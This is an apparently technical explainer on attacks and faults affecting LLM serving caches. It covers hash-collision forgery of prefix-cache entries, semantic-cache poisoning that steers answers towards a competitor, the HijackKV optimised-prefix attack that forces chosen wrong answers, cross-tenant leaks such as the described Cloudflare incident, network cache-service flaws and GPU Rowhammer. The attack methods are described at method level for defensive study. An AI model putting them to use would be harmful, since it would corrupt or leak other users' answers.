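An ordinary computer can compute five billion hashes, so an attacker who supplies both texts can find a collision even in a perfect 64-bit hash function. A strong function doesn't help if the engine discards most of its output. SGLang hashed some images with SHA-256 but reduced the result to 30 bits. A later version keeps 64 bits, which makes a collision much harder to find but still feasible.

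### Why Python's hash failed sooner

To replace a known system prompt, an attacker has to find another prompt with the same hash, which would take $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ tries with a perfect 64-bit hash function. Python's hash function is designed for speed and consists of simple, reversible steps. An attacker can therefore search from both ends and meet in the middle, which reduces the work to roughly ten billion steps. Wu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on two CPU cores and put the cost at $0.05. In their tests, the colliding prompts hit the planted entry in vLLM every time.

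For this to work, the attacker's computer and the server must calculate the same keys, and until 2023 they usually didn't. The first block has no previous hash, so vLLM used Python's empty value, `None`, in its place. Up to Python 3.11, the hash of `None` depended on where the object was in memory, which normally changed each time the program started. Python 3.12 made the hash constant, which removed this accidental protection, and vLLM servers began to compute the same keys everywhere.

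The February 2025 advisory rates the flaw at 2.6 out of 10, or "low", partly because it classes an attack as complex. Finding a collision turned out to be easy. Timing the attack is harder, because the real system prompt is nearly always in the cache already. But Wu and colleagues found that several chat services include the current date in their system prompts. Each new date changes the keys from the block containing it onwards, so those blocks briefly have no legitimate entry in the cache. An operator can narrow this gap by caching the next day's prompt in advance and keeping it in use.

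Because the hashes form a chain, a single collision can affect much more than one block. If the attacker's text continues with the genuine system prompt after the colliding block, all the following keys match too, and the state stored under them was computed with the attacker's text in context. The victim's last token still enters the model normally, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the reply matches neither what the attacker's prompt would have produced nor what the victim's should have. The 100% hit rate measures how often the lookup went wrong. They illustrate the effect on answers with worked examples and don't report a success rate over many prompts.

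### Random seeds and stronger functions

vLLM first repaired the flaw in version 0.7.2 by starting the chain of hashes from a random value, new at every start. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists no workaround, so operators had to upgrade. Without the starting value, an attacker cannot prepare a collision in advance and has to send prompts until one happens to hit. Wu and colleagues estimate this for a cache with 1.25 million keys and messages that bring 25 new ones:

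$$\frac{2^{64}}{25 \times 1{,}250{,}000} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{11} \text{ messages}$$

They round this up to $2^{40}$ messages and a cost of $88 million. The unrounded cost is nearer $47 million, which is still prohibitive, and that is for a collision with an arbitrary entry. A collision with one chosen block would take 1.25 million times as many messages.

Random starting values make it hard for several engines to share a cache, because each engine computes different keys for the same text. In *Submit #509958*, kexinoh (2025) reported the same flaw in AIBrix, a serving framework that ByteDance uses, and proposed a secret seed shared across the cluster. Recent vLLM releases again use a fixed starting value by default so that engines can share entries without extra configuration.

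A fixed starting value is safe with SHA-256, which vLLM added as an option in version 0.8.3 and later made the default. Anyone can compute the keys, but finding two texts with the same key would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. vLLM still offers xxHash, a faster non-cryptographic function, with a warning that it could leak private information between tenants. If an operator selects xxHash and leaves the starting value fixed, anyone can compute the keys, and the function is not designed to resist deliberate collisions.

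The gain in speed hardly justifies this. In the developers' discussion *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a contributor measured 0.34 milliseconds to hash 50,000 tokens with Python's function and 2.0 milliseconds with SHA-256, excluding serialisation. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation gave the extra time as about 6 milliseconds for a prompt of that length.

The next table shows how other projects differ. It combines Wu and colleagues' survey of prefix caches with the fixes that they and vLLM report. LMDeploy comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rtp-llm from Alibaba and TGI from Hugging Face.

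| Software | How it found prefixes | Open to deliberate collisions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Random start in 0.7.2, SHA-256 by default since 0.11 |
| AIBrix | xxHash | Yes | Random seed |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Developers confirmed the flaw; no fix reported |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | Yes | Developers confirmed the flaw; no fix reported |
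| TGI | xxHash | Yes | None reported |
| TensorRT-LLM | A function similar to FNV | No | – |
| SGLang | A tree of token sequences | No | – |

SGLang searches for the longest matching sequence of tokens, so an attacker has no prefix key to forge. Wu and colleagues also consider TensorRT-LLM safe but do not explain why, even though its hash, FNV, is not cryptographic. They could not examine closed services such as OpenAI's, whose hash functions are unknown.

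Even a strong hash protects the cache only if the server chooses what goes into it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists vLLM flaws from 2026 in which clients could set the key. In one, a service that ranks documents stored an intermediate result under an identifier that the client could set, so a second request with the same identifier replaced the first one's data. In another, the engine accepted processed images and hashes from the caller without checking that they matched. To prevent such flaws, the server has to compute the key itself from content it has checked.

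### Similar questions in a semantic cache

A semantic cache matches similar inputs on purpose, so a better hash function cannot protect it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the threshold is $\tau$, two questions can both match a stored entry even though their similarity to each other is only

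$$2\tau^2 - 1$$

At a threshold of 0.8 this is 0.28, so one stored answer can serve questions that have little in common. At a threshold of 0.95 it is about 0.81.

To poison such a cache, an attacker asks a question that resembles a common one but leads the model to give a harmful answer. The cache stores the pair, and people who later ask the common question receive the harmful answer. Wu and colleagues tried this on GPTCache with its default embedding model and a threshold of 0.8, simulating a customer service assistant for a subscription business. They first filled the cache with questions written by a language model, each with an addition that steered customers towards a competitor. They then sent the assistant 100 questions about cancelling from a public dataset.

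The paper's introduction gives a poisoned-hit rate of 75%, but its results section reports an average of 66% and a maximum of 72%, reached with more than 500 planted entries. Generating 500 such entries cost $0.75. In each run, the cache held only legitimate entries or only planted ones. On a live service, planted entries would compete with legitimate entries for the same questions, and the legitimate ones matched more often in the tests. The measured rates are therefore probably higher than an attacker would achieve on a service with much legitimate traffic.

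Adding retrieved documents to the question makes the problem worse if the cache computes its key from the combined text. In a simplified model, let $d$ stand for the shared documents and $q_1$ and $q_2$ for two unrelated questions, all three as perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the documents count three times as much as the question, the two combined texts have the similarity

$$\frac{(3d+q_1)\cdot(3d+q_2)}{\lVert 3d+q_1\rVert\,\lVert 3d+q_2\rVert} = \frac{9}{10}$$

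The result is well above 0.8, even though the questions have nothing in common. Real embeddings behave less neatly, but retrieval also raised the mean similarity in the tests, from about 0.77 to about 0.83, and 100 planted questions achieved what had previously taken 500. This test used a lower threshold of 0.6, the default in LangChain, a toolkit for such applications. Retrieval also corrected a few answers, but 92% of the hits returned a poisoned one. An operator can avoid the dilution by comparing the questions separately from the documents.

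Wu and colleagues tested three other remedies:

- **A stricter threshold.** With 500 planted entries, the poisoned-hit rate fell sharply above 0.75. Legitimate hits fell as well, so the cache saves less work.
- **A better embedding model.** OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large let fewer poisoned entries through than two smaller models while the cache was small. It costs 6.5 times as much as text-embedding-3-small.
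- **A second model that checks each hit.** This cut the average rate from 66% to 27% and added between 0.2 and 3 seconds before the answer begins.

GPTCache has adopted the third as a function that operators can configure. Even with it, more than a quarter of the test questions hit a planted entry. The first two remedies check only whether the questions are alike, and an attacker's question can be a very close paraphrase with a harmful answer. A service with a limited set of common questions would be safer if it let only reviewed answers into the shared cache.

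### Reusing a passage at any position

Zhang and colleagues argue that prefix caching is secure against ordinary users. Their proof assumes that the engine matches identical tokens. Many engines compare hashes instead, so the proof holds for them only if collisions are infeasible to find. Some engines reuse cache entries even when the preceding text differs, and for them even a perfect hash does not guarantee security.

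Some serving systems reuse a passage's cached state wherever the passage appears in a prompt, because prefix caching saves little when prompts contain the same documents in a different order or after different questions. LMCache, a commercial product that grew out of the research system CacheBlend, offers this position-independent reuse. The stored state of a passage still reflects the text that came before it, and deleting the state of that earlier text doesn't remove its influence. The lookup compares only the passage, so it finds an exact match and returns state from another conversation.

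The difference is large even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues measured deviations of about 50% in the keys and 25% in the values when a passage had different text before it. In a separate test with added noise, deviations of 20% were enough to change the output. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of the questions correctly when the engine computed everything afresh and 58% when it reused 30% of the context this way. Engines therefore recompute some of the reused entries, usually 10 to 20%. EPIC, for example, recomputes the first tokens of each passage.

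HijackKV turns this defect into an attack. The attacker uses a local copy of the model to search for a short text that, when placed before a common passage, makes the passage's state lead to a particular wrong answer. The attacker then sends the text and passage together to the service, as in the earlier FAQ example. The victim's prompt contains none of the attacker's words, so a filter that checks it finds nothing suspicious.

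Zhang and colleagues tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of four collections, two of them medical. The 94% success rate in their abstract counts every answer that changed. Averaged over all their main results, the models gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen about 90% of the time. This rate was 96% when the engine recomputed nothing, 87% with EPIC and 88% with CacheBlend, each of which recomputed 10% of the reused entries.

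The text has to be optimised to produce the chosen answer reliably. The optimised text, which was 32 tokens long, succeeded in every case. A random text of the same length never did, a plain instruction to give the answer succeeded in 17.5% of cases, and a longer passage of false information succeeded in 23.5%. Accidental reuse may therefore lower accuracy considerably but is unlikely to produce one specific wrong answer.

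The attack is much less precise without a copy of the target model. Texts optimised on Llama-3.1-8B produced the chosen answer in about 37% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B, 35% on Qwen3-8B and 11% on Qwen3-4B, although they changed the answer in some way far more often. The effect also weakens over a conversation, falling to 55% after 1,024 tokens of unrelated text and 47% after 2,048.

### Why recomputation and compression did not remove it

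If fresh state is correct, recomputing more of it should help, and it does. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen wrong answer appeared in the following percentages of cases:

| Share recomputed | Random choice of entries | EPIC | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 85 | 89 |
| 20% | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| 30% | 65 | 71 | 73 |
| 40% | 43 | 63 | 55 |
| 50% | 31 | 49 | 38 |

When 20% or more of the entries were recomputed, choosing them at random worked better than either of the methods that engines use. Those methods pick the entries that matter most for accuracy in normal use, which are evidently not the ones the attack works through. A recomputed entry may also still be tainted, because the engine computes it by attention over neighbouring entries that can still hold the old state. The attacker can also account for recomputation when searching for the attack text. In the tests, this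 raised the success rate by up to 19 percentage points, even when the attacker had guessed the engine's settings wrongly.

Zhang and colleagues tried two other ways of selecting which entries to recompute, raising the share to as much as 80%. At 80%, the chosen wrong answer still appeared in 11.5% of cases with one method and 13% with the other. The engine also recomputed about three and a half times as much as at 20%, which lost most of the savings from reuse.

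Compression fails for another reason. Engines save memory by deleting cache entries that receive little attention, but the attacker's search favours entries that strongly affect the answer, and these tend to receive a lot of attention. With several common compression methods, the attack still succeeded in 97% of cases on average. With two methods designed as defences against malicious prompts, which deleted half of the cache, the rate was still 79%.

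All of these tests ran offline and assumed that the cache held the attacker's version of the passage. On a live service, that version has to be cached before a legitimate one. A very popular passage probably has a legitimate entry already, and a rare one seldom appears in a victim's prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the attack most practical for moderately shared material, such as internal documents, code files and the instruction files that agents load.

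They suggest that an engine could refuse to reuse a passage if recomputing part of it reveals too large a deviation. They did not test this, and the threshold would be hard to set because harmless reuse already changes the keys by about half. They also reported the attack to the founders of a company that sells position-independent reuse and arranged further talks on safer designs.

An operator can avoid the problem by computing each shared passage's state separately from customers' prompts, with either no text or a fixed text before it, and using that version for every request. No tenant can then influence the state, and Zhang and colleagues consider such systems less exposed. The operator still has to declare this form of reuse and measure how much it reduces accuracy. If passages have to come from customers' prompts, the operator can at least restrict their reuse to the tenant who sent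 them.

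## Software faults in the handling of cache memory

A request can read the wrong state even when every lookup is correct and nobody is attacking. The engine allocates, fills, shares and frees KV blocks, and a bug in any of these steps can make a request read another request's values. Such bugs often go unnoticed because the server keeps running. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of inference engines in which more than 35% of bugs caused something other than a crash.

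### The Cloudflare exposure

Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai built for programming agents, on 27 August 2026. Cloudflare offers it with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, the longest text it can process. Prefill and decode run on separate machines, and the cache on the prefill GPUs had room for only 681,280 tokens, about 65% of the window. Cloudflare knew this before the launch, according to its report of 26 October, which Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) quotes at length. The company expected SGLang to reject prompts too long for the cache with an error.

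SGLang did refuse them, but a second fault let the refused requests continue:

| Step | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt longer than 681,280 tokens arrives | The engine returns an error | The engine marks the request as rejected and puts a one-token placeholder in its place |
| Prefill ends | The engine drops the rejected request | A check tests whether the request has finished, not whether the engine rejected it, and lets it through |
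| The cache moves to the decode machine | Nothing, since the request is over | Prefill supplies one page of data |
| Decode begins | Nothing | The model reads every page reserved for the full prompt |
| The customer gets a reply | An error code | A fluent answer with the normal success code, HTTP 200 |

If each page held 16 tokens, a 700,000-token prompt would need 43,750 pages. Prefill would fill only one of them, but the model would also read the other 43,749, which would contain nothing written for this request.

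Those pages still contained other customers' data because engines do not clear cache memory between requests. They write over it instead, which KIberblick describes as normal practice for speed. This is safe as long as the engine fills every slot before reading it. Clearing the pages would have prevented the leak but not the wrong answer, because a zeroed key still receives attention and the model would have answered a very long prompt after processing only a placeholder.

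The fault affected 155 responses between 27 August and 9 September, or about eleven a day. They contained data from requests that other customers had sent to the same model shortly before. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault, and the requests looked like ordinary work with long texts.

Cloudflare's tests before the launch checked status codes and streaming, and these answers would have passed both checks. A question about the last paragraph of a 700,000-token prompt would probably have exposed the problem.

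Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day Cloudflare reproduced it within 25 minutes and withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC. The model returned at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. The prefill cache now holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. SGLang rejects overlong requests before any data moves between machines, and a new check before each deployment compares cache size with context length.

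Other operators can make the same comparison, since SGLang logs the size of its cache at startup. KIberblick advises repeating the comparison after every change to the weights, their number format or the way the model is split across GPUs. According to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), SGLang 1.0.0, released on 4 December 2026, rejects some configuration settings that version 0.5 ignored or adjusted with only a warning.

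Cloudflare's status page recorded "increased errors" on 9 September but did not mention exposed data. The full account followed almost seven weeks later, and KIberblick found no mention in it of whether Cloudflare had told the affected customers. In August, Cloudflare had described a protection for its shared cache, but KIberblick's summary does not mention whether it was active for GLM-5.3, so the incident is not evidence for or against that protection.

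### Why this was a lifetime failure

The exposure broke the second half of the lifetime condition, which requires the engine to fill a slot for its current owner before anyone reads it. The mapping was correct because the engine had reserved those pages for this request, and the content condition held because nothing had altered the stored numbers after the last permitted write. The lookup condition does not apply to pages that the request should have filled itself.

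A checksum stored with each page at its last write would not have detected the fault, because the page still held exactly what an earlier request had written. To detect it, the engine would have had to record which slots the current request had filled.

### Writes that arrive late

On the day of Cloudflare's report, the SGLang team described a wider class of faults in the transfer of cache data between machines. In a made-up example, request A's prompt is on its way to page 12 of the decode machine:

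1. Request A ends early while the prefill machine is still sending its data.
2. The decode machine frees page 12 and gives it to request B.
3. B's keys and values arrive.
4. The rest of A's data arrives and overwrites them.

B then reads part of A's text. Programmers call using memory after it has been released "use-after-free", and the SGLang team calls this version "distributed use-after-free". It can happen because the transfer method, RDMA, lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Unless the software coordinates the two machines, the sender can keep writing to a page that the receiver has already reassigned.

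The fault does no harm if A's late data arrives before B's, because B's data then overwrites it. A tester may therefore have to repeat the same requests many times to see a wrong answer. The fault can occur with short prompts, even when the cache is large enough for the whole context window.

KIberblick reports that default configurations have had this weakness since SGLang 0.4, from early 2025. It affects installations that separate prefill from decode and transfer the cache with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. Version 0.5.21 protects the first two by default, while MORI needs 0.5.22. The SGLang team scheduled some corrections for 0.5.23 and is not adding the fixes to older branches. An optional checksum lets the decode machine compare the cache it received with what the prefill machine sent. It is off by default because of the overhead it adds, and it does not yet cover every model architecture.

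Together with bugs that Cheong and colleagues and Song and colleagues documented, these faults cover all four conditions:

| Software fault | What the request reads | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| The store identifies an adapter by path after its weights have changed | State from the old weights | Lookup |
| The GPU uses an outdated copy of the block table | A block meant for other data | Mapping |
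| The engine writes into a shared block at the wrong position | A wrong word in a shared prefix | Content |
| A transfer continues after its request has ended | Another request's data over its own | Content |
| The prefix cache still lists a block that the engine has freed | The new owner's data | Lifetime |
| A rejected request continues to decode | Old data in pages it never filled | Lifetime |

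### Searching with overlapping requests

A test that sends one request at a time cannot reveal a late write, because there is no second request for the write to damage. Such a test also rarely causes evictions, because a lone request on an idle engine has plenty of free blocks. Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF to test engines with concurrent requests and few free blocks. GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs.

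The fuzzer GRIEF varies a timetable of requests, whereas many fuzzers vary a single input, such as a file. The timetable specifies when each request starts, how long its prompt is, which prompts share a beginning and when a client cancels or disconnects. GRIEF runs the timetable on a live engine and records delays, memory use and cache events. It keeps timetables that produce strange behaviour or heavy load and changes them further, for example by joining the part of one that fills the cache to the part of another that puts the engine under pressure.

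Answers can differ between runs for harmless reasons, so GRIEF replays suspicious cases under controlled conditions, with the model always choosing the most probable token. If the replay gives a different answer, GRIEF finds the first token that differs and computes

$$\Delta = L(y') - L(y)$$

Here $y$ is the original token, $y'$ is the replay's token, and $L$ is a token's log-probability in the replay. GRIEF dismisses the case if $y$ is still among the most likely tokens and $\Delta$ is below a set tolerance.

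Suppose the replay gives its own token a probability of 0.45. If the original token has 0.44, $\Delta$ is about 0.02, and rounding could explain the difference. If the original token has 0.001, $\Delta$ is about 6.1, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The rule avoids false alarms, but it also misses real corruption that changes which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that single bit flips changed answers mainly in such cases, so GRIEF is poorly suited to finding damage that small.

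Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of vLLM and SGLang, using a model with half a billion parameters. Their paper of May 2026 counts 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers had confirmed 10 of them, and two had CVE numbers, with further requests pending. The breakdown in the paper adds up to only 13:

| Kind of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
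| State corruption and failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 | Wrong answers |
| Performance | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 | Extreme delays |
| Crash or standstill | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | Loss of service |

The seven faults in the first row can corrupt other users' answers, while the others mainly threaten availability. In one vLLM test, a single client repeatedly sent a certain kind of valid request, one at a time. During the 47 minutes this lasted, only 16 requests from the other clients received a first token. Before it began, their median time to first token was 12.1 milliseconds.

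In SGLang, an internal check turned a hidden fault into a visible crash. When requests for several adapters overlapped, the scheduler's record of active adapters no longer matched the set that the engine had loaded. The check found an invalid batch and stopped the server, which made the service unavailable but let the operator know that something was wrong.

### What the corrupted answers looked like

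Zhao and colleagues examined one cache bug, CVE-2026-7141, more closely with Qwen3-8B and two collections of mathematics problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the bug. The ordinary request made no difference. The triggering request led to wrong answers that were usually fluent and well formed, and the server did not crash. They do not report what share of the problems was affected, so the experiment shows that the bug can cause wrong answers but not how often it would.

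In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice that number at a party and 15 from her mother. Given the problem alone, the model correctly added 24, 48 and 15 to get 87. With the trigger, it left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials, which a reader would take for an ordinary mistake.

Another example is less clear. The model produced the correct answer, 20, then generated text questioning it and repeated its reasoning until the output was cut off. The scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer. The model never gave 40 as its conclusion, but a user would still have received a rambling, unfinished reply.

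The attacker's text did not end up in the corrupted answer. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, each affected answer stayed bit-for-bit identical. Their overview describes the wrong value as copied from another request, which doesn't fit this result if the other request is the trigger. The answer 63 can also be explained without an outside number, since it is the sum of two numbers in the problem. An attacker could therefore use this bug to make an answer wrong but not to choose the wrong answer, whereas the attacker in *HijackKV* can choose it.

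The paper attributes the bug to stale cache state that the engine reuses under a particular schedule. That sounds like a lifetime failure, but a mapping error could look the same from outside. Zhao and colleagues withhold the trigger to protect servers that operators have not yet updated.

The researchers point out that eight hours without a finding would not prove an engine safe. They also say that distributed deployments, among other settings, may need extra adapters and measurements. The Cloudflare fault and SGLang's late writes both arise in distributed deployments, so an operator who separates prefill from decode cannot assume that tests on one machine cover such faults.

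### Cache services on the network

Splitting an engine across machines creates another way to tamper with the cache. The machines must exchange messages about which blocks are ready, where to fetch them and when to free them. If the service that receives these messages accepts them from anyone, an outsider with network access can send their own and influence how the cache is managed.

Some of these services also had a more basic flaw. *CVE-2026-76850*, a blog post about LMDeploy, explains that the engine used Python's pickle format for messages between its prefill and decode machines. Unpacking a pickle can run code that the sender has hidden inside it. LMDeploy checked each message's type only after unpacking it, too late to stop such code from running. The service also required no credentials unless the operator had set API keys. The flaw affected versions from 0.9.2 until 0.16.0 fixed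 it.

An attacker who runs code inside the engine does not need a cache bug. A cache port open to the network can therefore give an outsider the same access as the threat model's insider in a single step.

SGLang has had similar problems. NVIDIA's *SGLang Release 26.05* warns that an internal scheduler port becomes reachable when an operator sets the engine to listen on all network interfaces, as SGLang's official examples do. NVIDIA advises keeping SGLang's service interfaces off untrusted networks. In a note for CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, Cullen describes another flaw involving pickle. SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle, but it was still the default format for internal messages when Cullen wrote. Cullen recommends turning pickle off, separating the network and disabling unused endpoints.

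A safer message format stops the hidden code but does not identify the sender. A harmless-looking instruction to free a block could still break the lifetime condition if it came from the wrong machine, so the machines also need to authenticate one another. The component in front of the engine may not provide this authentication. According to PyTorchKR, version 0.1.0 of SGLang's new router supports neither encrypted connections nor checks of clients' API keys.

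### Why users blame the model

Another SGLang user reported the fault behind the exposure on 6 July 2026, 52 days before Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3. KIberblick notes that the report described the fault as nonsense in the output, not as a data leak. That was a reasonable reading. Language models sometimes invent names or become incoherent, so a user who sees an unfamiliar name in an answer can easily assume the model made it up.

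The length of the prompts made the Cloudflare leak even harder to recognise. A text of 681,280 tokens is roughly half a million English words, and few people know everything in a document collection or codebase of that size. A customer who found a strange passage in the reply could easily have assumed it came from their own files.

A fault in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code led to similar confusion, although it did not concern the KV cache. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a caching change that should have deleted old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. Because of a coding error, Claude Code deleted it again on every later turn. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Two other changes affected different users at different times, so the three together looked like a vague decline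 in the model. The extra cache misses also used up customers' limits faster than expected, which was a clue outside the model's text.

Retrying a prompt can reinforce a user's mistaken belief about what caused a bad answer. If a cache fault depends on what other customers are doing at that moment, the second attempt probably succeeds, and the user attributes the first answer to chance. The Cloudflare fault behaved differently, because every overlong prompt could trigger it. Even the rerun test with empty caches would have misled an operator, because the answer would have stayed bad on the same worker and on any other with the same configuration, which is the result expected from prompt injection.

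An operator can avoid that mistake by also rerunning the request on a different engine, or on one with enough cache for the whole prompt. Searching the customer's prompt for any unfamiliar text in the answer also helps, because injected instructions have to be somewhere in the request and another customer's data normally is not. If the search finds nothing, the model may still have invented the text, but the operator should compare it with other customers' recent requests before closing the complaint.

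## Bit flips in memory hardware

Even a bug-free serving engine depends on its memory chips to keep every bit as the engine wrote it. Bits sometimes flip by accident, and Rowhammer lets a program cause flips in memory that it has no permission to write to. The damage to a KV cache depends on which bit flips. A flip in a stored value usually changes only some answers, while a flip in the block table can bring another customer's text into a request.

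### How Rowhammer works

Main memory and graphics memory both consist of DRAM chips, which store each bit as charge in a capacitor. These capacitors sit in cells arranged in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any cell in it. Each activation drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. The memory controller normally restores the charge in time by refreshing every row at a regular interval, which is 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. Rowhammer succeeds when a program activates rows so often between two refreshes that a cell in a neighbouring row loses enough charge to flip its bit.

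Newer memory chips pack their cells more tightly and tend to need fewer activations to flip a bit. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites minimums of about 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type.

The attacking program accesses only its own memory, so the operating system's memory protection doesn't block it. But the attacker can't flip arbitrary bits. The weak cells are in different places on each chip, and each tends to flip in only one direction. The attacker has to find these cells and then get the victim's data into one of them at the right moment.

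Memory makers have added a defence that tracks the most active rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed it.

### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

*GPUHammer* (2025) reported Rowhammer flips in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card. After about 30 hours of hammering per memory bank, four banks had produced eight flips in total. No flips appeared on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server GPU that uses a different type of memory, HBM2e. The flips on the A6000 made a neural network less accurate by changing its weights.

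Later attacks targeted the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can reach. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips in these tables to give an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory. They read another program's cryptographic keys and altered a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. They also took control of the host computer even though its IOMMU, which limits the main memory a device can reach, was on. Hu and colleagues, and Wan, Guo and colleagues in *GeForge*, demonstrated similar takeovers with the IOMMU off.

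Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a much more intense way of hammering and compared the yields on the same model of card:

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Less accurate neural network |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to all main memory, IOMMU off |
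| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with error correction on |

An RTX A5000 had an even higher rate, at 377,552 flips per GB. Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all of the A6000s among them were vulnerable.

Attacks on other GPUs have failed so far. GPUThor produced no flips on an RTX 4090, an L4, an L40, several workstation cards of the newer Ada generation or an A30 with HBM2 memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. These results are encouraging for operators whose server GPUs use HBM, but they show only that the known patterns fail. Improved attacks raised the number of flips on the A6000 from 16 per GB to more than 114,000 per GB in little over a year.

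### What error-correcting memory stops

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. From their tests with ECC switched on, Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes. The effect depends on how many bits flip within such a group:

| Flips in 16 bytes | What the GPU does |
|---|---|
| One | Corrects the bit and carries on |
| Two | Detects the error and stops every program on the GPU |
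| Three | Can mistake them for a single error, flip a fourth bit and carry on |

In the GPUThor tests with ECC enabled, hammering four banks caused 94 detected errors and one silent error. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each forced a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that these resets could make a cloud server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. Some newer server GPUs can confine such an error to the program it affects.

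Detection also came slightly late, so a program already running on the GPU could use the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped it. That was long enough for a takeover through the page tables. A damaged cache block is less useful to an attacker in that time because the crash also ends the victim's request. Two flips in a group therefore mainly threaten the cache's availability, while three threaten its integrity.

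With ECC on, a single flip never reaches attention, so the single-flip experiments described below apply to GPUs without ECC. A silent error of the kind that Lin and colleagues observed can still get past ECC. It leaves four wrong bits in sixteen bytes, which hold eight numbers of a 16-bit cache, so it can damage at most four of those numbers.

Such GPUs are easy to rent. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and the GPUThor team used a provider that did not let customers turn it on. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows the card by up to 10%. NVIDIA had recommended it as the main protection against Rowhammer. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the company issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers scheduled the release of their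 exploit code for 15 November.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Most of the cache experiments use BF16, which divides its 16 bits into three parts. Bit 15 is the sign $S$. Bits 14 to 7 form the exponent $E$, a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets the scale. Bits 6 to 0 form the mantissa $M$, which gives the digits. For ordinary numbers, with $E$ between 1 and 254, the value is

$$v = (-1)^S \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{128}\right)$$

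The number 0.5 has $S = 0$, $E = 126$ and $M = 0$. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes $M$ to 1 and the value to about 0.504. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to $E$ and gives $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. If $E$ reaches 255, the value becomes infinity or "not a number", a marker for an invalid result that spreads through later calculations.

Other exponent flips can have less effect. The stored exponent of 0.5 is 126, or 01111110 in binary, so flipping any of the six ones lowers the exponent and shrinks the value towards zero. The value then changes by less than 0.5, whereas flipping the sign bit changes it by 1.0.

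### 2,400 single flips

Yamamoto and Matsuura measured the effect of each position by software fault injection. They patched vLLM to flip one bit in a randomly chosen value within the six shared prefix blocks of Qwen3-8B. They sent the same 2 to 32 simultaneous requests before and after each flip and compared the answers of up to 128 tokens. The model always picked the most probable token. In 60 control trials without a flip, every answer was identical the second time, so the flips caused the differences in the main experiment.

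Each of the 16 positions had 150 trials. The table shows some of the results and, as an example, the effect on the value 0.5. A trial counts as a collapse if every answer changed and the new text had almost nothing in common with the old.

| Bit | Part of the number | 0.5 becomes | Mean share of requests changed | Collapses in 150 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 | 19.8% | 0 |
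| 6 | Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 | 42.7% | 0 |
| 7 | Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 45.0% | 0 |
| 8 | Exponent | 0.125 | 40.9% | 0 |
| 11 | Exponent | 0.000008 | 49.9% | 1 |
| 12 | Exponent | $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 56.9% | 24 |
| 13 | Exponent | $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ | 54.2% | 24 |
| 14 | Highest exponent bit | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ | 91.9% | 127 |
| 15 | Sign | −0.5 | 45.9% | 0 |

At 13 of the 16 bit positions (bits 0 to 11 and the sign), fewer than 1% of trials collapsed. The changed answers there were fluent and on topic, which is silent divergence. In one example, a flip in the mantissa changed a suggested label for an atom from helium to oxygen but left the rest of the sentence intact, so a user would have no reason to suspect the hardware.

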